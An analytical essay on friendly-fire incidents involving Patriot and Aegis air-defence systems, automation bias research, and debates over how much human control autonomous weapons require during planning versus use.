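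The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The software identified such missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe (IFF) query. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

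The battery sent the Tornado an encrypted IFF query and got no answer. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The Board found that the battery's encrypted equipment worked throughout and that a reply to it would have prevented the engagement. This contradicts Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which concludes that the battery couldn't have seen the Tornado's signal even if the aircraft had been sending one.

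The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to *Army of None*, the lieutenant in charge asked other units whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been in the right position. The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

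Accounts differ on the battery's mode. Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. But the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile, and so did the US Central Command's investigation, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Neither public summary names the mode. Most likely, the computer identified the track and a person approved the shot. The British inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it meant that the battery was cut off from its battalion. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, warns that the word can have this meaning.

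Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and Central Command found no negligence. The Board named the rules as a cause, because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. It also criticised the planning of the Tornado's route, which had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

### New rules, and the F/A-18

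According to *Army of None*, the Army responded quickly by ordering crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Crews also kept their launchers on standby, so the system could track targets but could not fire until someone readied the launchers. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

Firing at an anti-radiation missile now took two human steps, readying the launchers and approving the shot. Firing at a ballistic missile took only the first step, after which the computer would fire unless somebody stopped it.

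Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary of its inquiry, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. As the reports came in, operators at all three sites grew more confident that they were seeing the same real missile.

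The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". John Hawley, a psychologist who later studied both shootdowns for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the director only wanted the battery to prepare to fire, but did not know, or had forgotten, that it was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired two missiles, which struck one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the inquiry also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the public summary did not explain how.

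*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of what the battery's crew saw. The screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. Intelligence briefings before the war had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area. The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but impact seemed only seconds away, and the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. These details call for some caution because Riggs's sources also said that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British inquiry.

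Nobody has publicly settled what the radars were tracking. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley and *Army of None* describe a false track that matched no real missile or aircraft and was probably caused by interference between Patriot radars. In their account, the interceptors flew to where the supposed missile should have been, and their seekers found the jet. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents.

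The remedy for a mistaken engagement depends on its cause. Better IFF helps if the computer has misidentified a real aircraft. It can't correct a false track, because no aircraft is there to reply, and the lack of a reply looks like further evidence of an enemy.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. Central Command told reporters in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

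### What the change of mode left unchanged

After the Tornado accident, the Army tightened the procedure for the type of target involved. The next error involved a different type, for which automatic mode was still on. *Army of None* points out that nothing at the time suggested the system might mistake aircraft for ballistic missiles, so leaving it on was understandable.

The launcher rule also changed the meaning of an ordinary order. In automatic mode, making launchers ready had become the last human decision before firing, although it sounded like preparation. The tactical director therefore released the missiles without having decided to fire. A semi-automatic setting for ballistic missiles would have prevented this, at the risk of responding too late to a real missile. Calling the step "release automatic fire" might also have prevented it, because the director would have been less likely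 to mistake the order for a precaution.

The Army could not retrain the crews or give them new software, displays and communications in a few days. The crews also kept their habits. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Adding a human step is a weak safeguard if the person has learned to agree with the system.

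Two episodes in Riggs's account suggest that time to check the data and a reason to doubt the screen helped more. On the night White died, a battery about 100 miles to the south was ordered to launch at the other F/A-18, whose symbol had also changed to that of a missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw fifteen missile symbols at once. It had the same equipment as before and even worse communications, having lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

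Doubt is risky too, because a crew that ignores fifteen symbols could also ignore a real missile. Hawley describes a similar problem with the stricter rules that followed the second shootdown. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each shot. A ballistic missile would often have arrived before the approval did. Iraq fired no more of them, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

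### Why the screen was so convincing

The operators who saw White's jet as a missile had three reports that agreed. How strongly this agreement pointed to a real missile depends on whether the reports could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds that a track is a real missile start at 1 to 100, and that each station is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 10 to 100, a probability of about 9%. If the three reports are independent, they raise the odds to 1,000 to 100, or about 91%. But if the same interference or misleading flight path caused all three, the second and third reports add no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%. The two situations would look almost identical to operators in a control cabin.

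A missile symbol was also weaker evidence in Iraq than in the war engineers had designed the system for. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, an accuracy of 99.98% on friendly aircraft. It would still have produced about nine false missile symbols, as many as the real ones, so an operator who saw a missile symbol should have been only 50% sure it was real. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made only about 1% of the symbols false.

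These error rates are invented, but they show how the same software can be reliable enough to trust in one war and not in another. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training.

### When people misread correct data

Mistaken engagements can happen even when a person weighs the evidence and decides on every shot, a safeguard the Patriot cases might suggest. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do, and gave permission to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner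 and killed all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. The Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them reported a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The consoles gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings during a gun battle.

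Fogarty's investigation attributed much of the error to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious tendency to make the evidence fit the situation people expect. The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. After the missile strike on the USS Stark the year before, the Navy had made it clearer that captains need not wait for an aircraft to shoot first. The gunboats were already threatening the crew, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

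The crew would have done better to believe the machine's data, so automation bias does not explain this error. If they had let Aegis fire by itself, the airliner's fate would have depended on the doctrine statement in force. Under a statement covering every closing aircraft that gave no friendly military reply, Aegis would have destroyed the airliner too, perhaps sooner. It would not have fired if the statement had excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes.

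A frightened crew that is unsure about an aircraft may decide that it is hostile. People who call human decision the safe default are usually thinking of a person who would hold fire instead. Holding fire can also be dangerous, as it was for the Stark's crew. Requiring a person's approval makes a mistaken attack less likely only if that person has usable evidence and is willing to weigh it against what everyone expects.

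More time and a direct view of the target don't guarantee correct identification either. In April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by eye, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. The attack killed 26 people, according to the GAO (1997), the auditing arm of Congress. On 24 March 2003, a day after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot thought an enemy radar had targeted the plane and fired a missile at the radar. It was a Patriot radar, and the missile damaged it but hurt nobody.

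### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Central Command statement that both crew members ejected safely. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg had the Aegis system.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The ship's crew had been dealing with missile and drone attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and mistook jets returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles. The ship also fired at a second jet but missed. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong on the information available at the time. They cited too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion within it, and a watch team that did not challenge the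 captain forcefully enough.

Both crews fired at friendly aircraft that they took for missiles, but investigators reached different verdicts. They cleared the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado because little in front of the crew contradicted the computer. In the Gettysburg case, the investigators thought that the captain had enough information to reach a different answer. The comparison follows the logic of the reasonable-commander test. It also shows why a crew member's willingness to object matters, because the evidence that would have saved the jet has to reach the person who decides.

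### One officer's account from the ground

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a mistake in which the evidence came mainly from trusted colleagues, rather than mostly through a screen as in an air-defence cabin. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon during a night and day of fighting in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, which went to the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

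This is one officer's testimony, written seventeen years later, and nobody can check it against a recording as investigators did for the Vincennes. But as in the second Patriot shootdown, several sources agreed and the person in charge took their agreement as confirmation. The snipers and machine-gunners had probably heard the same warnings about an approaching enemy, so their reports may not have been independent. The platoon's air support and working radios did not prevent the mistake.

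Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, with AI informing them. Ramos also thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. The story supports the claim about such a system better than it supports keeping the decision with people. It shows that a skilled leader can be wrong when all the inputs agree, but not that a machine would have done worse. Ramos argues separately against delegation, on the grounds that software works with statistical patterns and can't infer intent or read a social situation. Soldiers have to do this when, for example, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

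Whether a setting suits automation depends on the traffic and on how well the sensors can tell it apart. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. The Patriot record shows that this is too simple, because airspace can be both crowded and hard for sensors to sort. Hawley describes the lower airspace in which Patriot operates as cluttered and ambiguous, and in 2003 it was full of friendly aircraft.

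### Which conditions automation relieves, and which it worsens

Five conditions recur in these cases, though not every case has all five. Automation can ease or worsen each one.

| Condition | How automation can help | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of attack | Software applies the same criteria however frightened the crew is | The criteria may reflect the wrong threat, and a hostile label confirms what the crew already fears |
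| Little time | The computer tracks and classifies targets faster than people can | Less time remains between an order and a shot in which to notice a mistake |
| Fatigue | Software takes over long calculations and continuous watching | Operators with little to do lose attention before a sudden decision |
| Lost communications | The weapon can defend itself without outside help | It continues to apply its criteria without information that might correct them |
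| Poor identification data | The computer can compare many signals and flag conflicts | Missing or ambiguous data can appear on the screen as a definite label |

Automation's advantage is greatest when time is short. But part of the time pressure in these cases came from doctrine. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early, although waiting would probably have corrected the computer's label. A force can sometimes give its people more time by telling them when it is safe to wait.

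Crews that expect an attack need a different kind of help. An automatic warning that a reported fact conflicts with the recorded data would be more useful to them than another "hostile" label. On the Vincennes, a display showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough to break the crew's shared belief that it was attacking. Patriot's software gave crews little help of this kind in 2003, because checking a target's speed took a deliberate step that they had no time to take.

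Automation probably handles lost communications worse than any other condition. The Board of Inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew in the Tornado case more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A person who is cut off can ask for help by radio, as the lieutenant did, or decide to be more cautious because of it. A program does either only if engineers have written it to respond that way when a link fails. Working links don't prevent every mistake, and in the F/A-18 case they carried one error from post to post.

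People can also misjudge a target when communications fail, even without an automatic weapon. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed poor communications links and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately given what they knew.

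There is less evidence on fatigue. The clearest example here is Ramos's long firefight. The Tornado shootdown happened in the middle of the night, but the British summary does not list tiredness among its causes. For air-defence crews, boredom may matter as much as exhaustion. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation reduces the work during the long quiet hours but also gives operators less practice for the minute of panic.

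The conditions also make one another worse. The Board thought the battery's isolation might have made it harder to obtain the unencrypted IFF codes, so lost communications may also have led to poor identification data. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. Automating one step does little to fix problems that spread across several steps.

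### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on which incidents are counted and what they are divided by. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. *Army of None* gives 25%, or three incidents out of 12, because it includes the F-16 that fired at a Patriot. Measured against the 41,000 coalition sorties, two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. The 18% is the share of Patriot's engagements in this war that hit a friend, and the last figure is roughly the danger to a pilot on a single flight. Neither gives the chance that a crew would make a mistake when the computer labelled an aircraft as a missile.

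Estimating that chance also requires knowing how often crews saw a false label and held fire, but few of those cases lead to an inquiry. Riggs witnessed one in Kuwait before the invasion. A ballistic missile symbol appeared on the screens of a battalion's operations centre, and an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A shootdown would have been investigated, but this near miss became known only because a reporter was there.

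The same gap makes it hard to compare people with machines. An Army study of friendly-fire incidents between 2001 and 2008, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, found that human error was a primary cause of many of them. Forty of the incidents were serious accidents, which killed 30 soldiers in total. But people make most decisions to fire in war, so they would account for most of the mistakes even if they were more careful than any machine. A fair comparison would require counting how often people and automatic weapons faced similar targets, including every time they correctly held fire.

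## What a supervisor can still decide after activation

While a weapon is in automatic mode, the person overseeing it can still tighten its limits, break off one engagement or take it out of that mode. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine a task, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. Doing nothing is also a choice, because the weapon will then fire at whatever meets its criteria.

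Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes the operator's functions as guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating engagements. Guiding means authorising updates and adjustments that keep the weapon in line with the law and the commander's intent. Public debate concentrates on terminating, which amounts to a veto over an action the weapon has begun. The protection this veto gives varies enormously between weapons and situations.

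### What a working veto requires

A supervisor can stop a wrong engagement only if they notice it, understand that it is wrong, and have time to react, the authority to stop it, and a control that works.

A change in the situation becomes harder to notice as one person oversees more weapons. Someone watching eight drones may be looking at the wrong screen when one of them selects a school bus as a target. *Tools of war and virtue*, an article on how armed forces can lose ethical skills, warns that any single operator may lack the overview needed to see that the situation has changed.

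To understand the situation, supervisors need some source of information other than the computer's label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had almost no other information. Supervisors also have to know what the weapon will do next, which the tactical director in the F/A-18 case apparently did not know.

Even an alert supervisor who understands the problem may not have time to intervene. The gun on USS Jarrett finished its burst before anyone could have stopped it.

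Written permission to stop the weapon may not give an operator authority in practice if they expect to be blamed for every missile that gets through but not for following the computer. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat judgment as an obligation or as friction to minimise.

The supervisor's control may also fail. Jamming can cut the link to a drone, and a command that prevents the next launch will not stop a missile already in flight unless the missile can receive an order to abort.

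The veto works only if all five steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps did, the veto works only 59% of the time. If four steps succeed 99% of the time and the fifth only 10%, it works less than 10% of the time. A better display therefore helps little when the supervisor has only two seconds to use it.

Other writers divide the requirements differently. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts ask for knowledge of the situation and of how the system makes targeting decisions, the capacity to question the machine, and the ability to abort. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a longer list from Schwarz, which adds a predictable and well-tested system, trained operators and the chance to intervene in time. Neither list includes authority, perhaps because it seems obvious. But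 a force can't assume that people will speak up, as the Gettysburg's watch team showed.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

Suppose a weapon begins 1,000 engagements and one of them is wrong. Its supervisor recognises 90% of wrong engagements but also mistakes 2% of right ones for wrong. On average, the supervisor would stop about 20 right engagements and 0.9 wrong ones, so about 96% of the vetoes would be mistakes. If the weapon were wrong 100 times in 1,000, the same supervisor would stop 90 wrong engagements and 18 right ones, and about 17% of the vetoes would be mistakes.

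The figures are invented, but they show why people stop objecting to a machine that is usually right. The supervisor of the more reliable weapon and everyone else in the room soon learn that a veto is usually an error. Deferring to the weapon is then sensible on most days, but the habit leaves nobody ready to veto the rare engagement that is wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments in other fields, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's software can therefore reduce its errors while making the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain.

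Operators follow the machine partly to save effort. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the mind as a "cognitive miser" that looks for the least tiring way to solve a problem, such as accepting an answer a computer has already produced. They add a less innocent motive, which they call moral buffering. If the wrong person dies, an operator who followed the machine can share the blame with it and with whoever bought it.

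Supervisors lose skill as well as attention, because people who only watch get little practice. They also have to take over when the computer has trouble with a case, and such cases are often hard for people too. Bode and Watts say that automation has left air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fear that ethical judgment will decline in the same way, since people who seldom weigh a decision to shoot may become worse at it.

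### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a supervisor lets a gun fire at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a supervisor ignores an approaching missile because the gun has not reacted.

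People can also reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct Aegis data about the airliner. The same tendency could lead a supervisor to switch off a gun that was about to stop a real missile.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants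 could then change their own. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

Participants' experience with AI affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more experience, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

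These percentages measure reliance, which isn't always bias, since they include people who dropped a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. In a further analysis, among people who had done badly in practice, changes of answer were right only about half the time for those with the least AI background, but nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Among these poor performers, experience seems to have made people better at telling good advice from bad.

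A bigger difficulty in applying the results to crews is that trained operators can do the task, or should be able to, whereas participants did hardly better than guessing between two answers. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may be sensible behaviour by people who couldn't do the task.

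### Cadets, officers and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time they received it, compared with about 18% for the survey group. Both figures adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. As a share of all AI advice in those rounds, right or wrong, the unadjusted rates were 3.9% and 9.0%.

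The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advice. Comparable members of the public barely reacted to either difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, though they say their study can't prove it. Timing could also explain the difference, since the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52%, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores corrects for this only as far as five rounds can measure skill.

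The study is less useful on algorithm aversion than its headline figures suggest. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But it counted participants as rejecting advice if they did not change their answer. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the number expected if the sample included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. Many of the cadets counted as averse had therefore probably already given the right answer and kept it.

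Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

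These participants resemble real users more closely than students do, and imitating a real system makes the task more realistic. Still, the comparison shows only that they were more reluctant to rely on the AI than on people. Whether that was a mistake depends on which source was more accurate. Soldiers who know they are in a study may also be more careful than soldiers under pressure to find targets. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

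An institution's rules can affect targeting decisions more than an individual operator's bias does. According to early press reports, Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, an operator with perfectly calibrated trust in the system would still have approved many doubtful targets, because the rules allowed it.

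In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels on a screen affect the decision to shoot. In 2024 they showed trainee officers short video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers with a weapon, camera or phone. Each trainee saw 12 clips, with labels that were correct, incorrect or missing, and used a mouse to aim and fire. The first round had 54 trainees and the second had 27 different ones, for which the researchers blurred and darkened the footage.

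The labels had no significant effect in either round, so correct labels did not reliably help the trainees, although wrong ones did not mislead them. Many shot a person holding an unusually shaped camera. In the clearer footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision about someone in military clothing was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when they held the camera. A supervisor who is sure of what they see may therefore ignore a warning that would have saved someone.

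With so few trainees, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, which some trainees found too slow to feel urgent, and only ten of the 81 had ever operated a remote weapon. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. More of them said the labels had influenced their decisions when the footage was blurred, though the results did not show this. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports excessive trust among people who judged deliberately ambiguous images with an AI that gave random feedback. People probably rely on a machine more when they can't see for themselves, as is usual for someone reading radar symbols in a control cabin.

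After months of working together, a robot adviser does not seem to have more influence than a human one. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 did so again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The study had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

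Supervisors may feel less responsible for a decision even when it is still theirs to make. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems, and the systems' behaviour also influenced their choices.

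None of these experiments reproduces the work of supervising an automatic weapon. In the aircraft task, people formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, which probably protected them from relying on it too much. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first. The advice was also wrong half the time, but inattention is most dangerous with machines that are nearly always right. And a task lasting minutes can't show how people perform hours into a quiet watch. A closer test would put qualified crews at their own consoles for full shifts, with a few hidden errors among many correct engagements. Without such a test, the low error rate of West Point cadets is weak evidence that a crew's veto will work.

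### Judgment before activation or during use

Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about how much to rely on that veto. Deveraux places most of the human judgment in planning, and would treat a lawful engagement as sufficiently controlled if a certified staff has planned it. Just Security also emphasises earlier decisions, by designers who choose the training data and by commanders who set the target types, area and duration. It argues that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, because they face fatigue, overload and machines that act too fast for them. Unlike Deveraux, it keeps the operator as a final safeguard and acknowledges that no test can predict every outcome.

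Bode and Watts, by contrast, consider control at the moment of use decisive. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their account, armed forces handed over one task after another until operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, and governments came to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable. They want international law to require that operators can understand and question each targeting decision.

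Their cases show that supervision can be very limited in practice, but both sides can use them as evidence. Someone who reads about an operator with ten seconds and a misleading screen might conclude that states should restore the operator's role, or that they should stop relying on it and set tighter limits before activation.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two members of the campaigning group ICRAC, try to say when control during use is necessary. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

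1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks the target with no further human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and allow less control only under internationally agreed exceptions. They reject the fifth level entirely. They argue mainly against the Dutch government's "wider loop" view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They reply that planners can't judge a target nobody knew about when the weapon was launched, and that this is especially dangerous where civilians are present.

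These arguments are stronger for some weapons than for others. The table compares a gun that defends a ship for a few minutes with an armed drone that searches an area for several hours.

| What the supervisor needs | Gun defending a ship for minutes | Drone searching an area for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | One person can watch throughout | Attention fades, and a target may appear in the fifth hour |
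| Understanding | Few harmless objects fly like a missile | Many harmless objects may resemble a target |
| Time | Seconds | Often minutes, if the drone can circle before attacking |
| Authority | The commander is aboard the same ship | The commander who knows the plan may be far away |
| Working control | A console connected directly to the gun | A radio link that an enemy may jam |

### A gun that defends a ship for minutes

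Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the fourth level, supervision with a right to override, for weapons such as the Phalanx that defend crewed ships or bases. But the override may be of little use against a fast missile, and the gun then operates much as it would at the fifth level, which they reject. If the gun is still acceptable, it must be mostly because of the setting, which a commander judges before activation. The planning side therefore has the better argument on this weapon.

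Bode and Watts's conditions are harder to reconcile with such a gun, which leaves no time to question its decisions. A navy would have to either apply the conditions strictly and give up automatic fire against the missiles that most require it, or accept the decision to switch on the gun as control, as the planning side proposes.

The supervisor can still make useful decisions between engagements. If a helicopter has to take off unexpectedly, the supervisor can take the gun out of automatic mode before the helicopter enters the gun's field of fire. The supervisor has much more time to do this than to veto a burst, but must know about the helicopter, as an officer aboard the ship normally would.

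### A drone that searches an area for hours

Planning is weakest on long missions, because the facts behind a plan have more time to change. Suppose they hold for six hours on average before something important changes, with a change equally likely at any moment. The chance that the plan is still sound after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/6), which is over 99% after two minutes but about 43% after five hours. If nobody checks, a drone on a five-hour mission will spend an average of about 96 minutes searching under an outdated plan.

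If a supervisor checks the plan every half hour and recalls the drone when the facts have changed, the average falls to about nine minutes. The supervisor decides ten times whether the mission should continue, which suits human attention much better than watching a screen for five hours. They do not have to catch a wrong shot in the last seconds.

The half-hourly check works only if it uses information from outside the drone. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and that people can't be relied on to notice. A supervisor who sees only the drone's own labels may therefore approve a plan that has already failed. A patrol's report that refugees are using the road would be a much better reason to recall the drone than those labels. Planning can't foresee such changes, as its critics say, but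 a supervisor won't necessarily see them either.

Longer missions also make it more practical to approve individual attacks. If a drone can circle for three minutes after finding a vehicle, a person has time to look at the picture and ask another unit, so the reason for letting the Phalanx fire by itself does not apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, in which a weapon waits over an area for a target, as a strong reason to require more human control. They treat swarming and decisions the weapon has learned to make the same way. They would relax the default, so that a person only has to approve the program's choice, when planners have already located the targets, or when the setting is well structured and someone has confirmed that no civilians are there.

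Jamming is the difficult case because a supervisor without a link can neither make a half-hourly check nor approve each attack. Deveraux regards jamming as one of the reasons to use an autonomous weapon. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, a drone that loses its link could not attack, even if its target were a radar station that planners had identified that morning. That seems too strict for a fixed target in an empty desert an hour after launch, when a last approval would add little, but right for a drone looking for trucks near a town.

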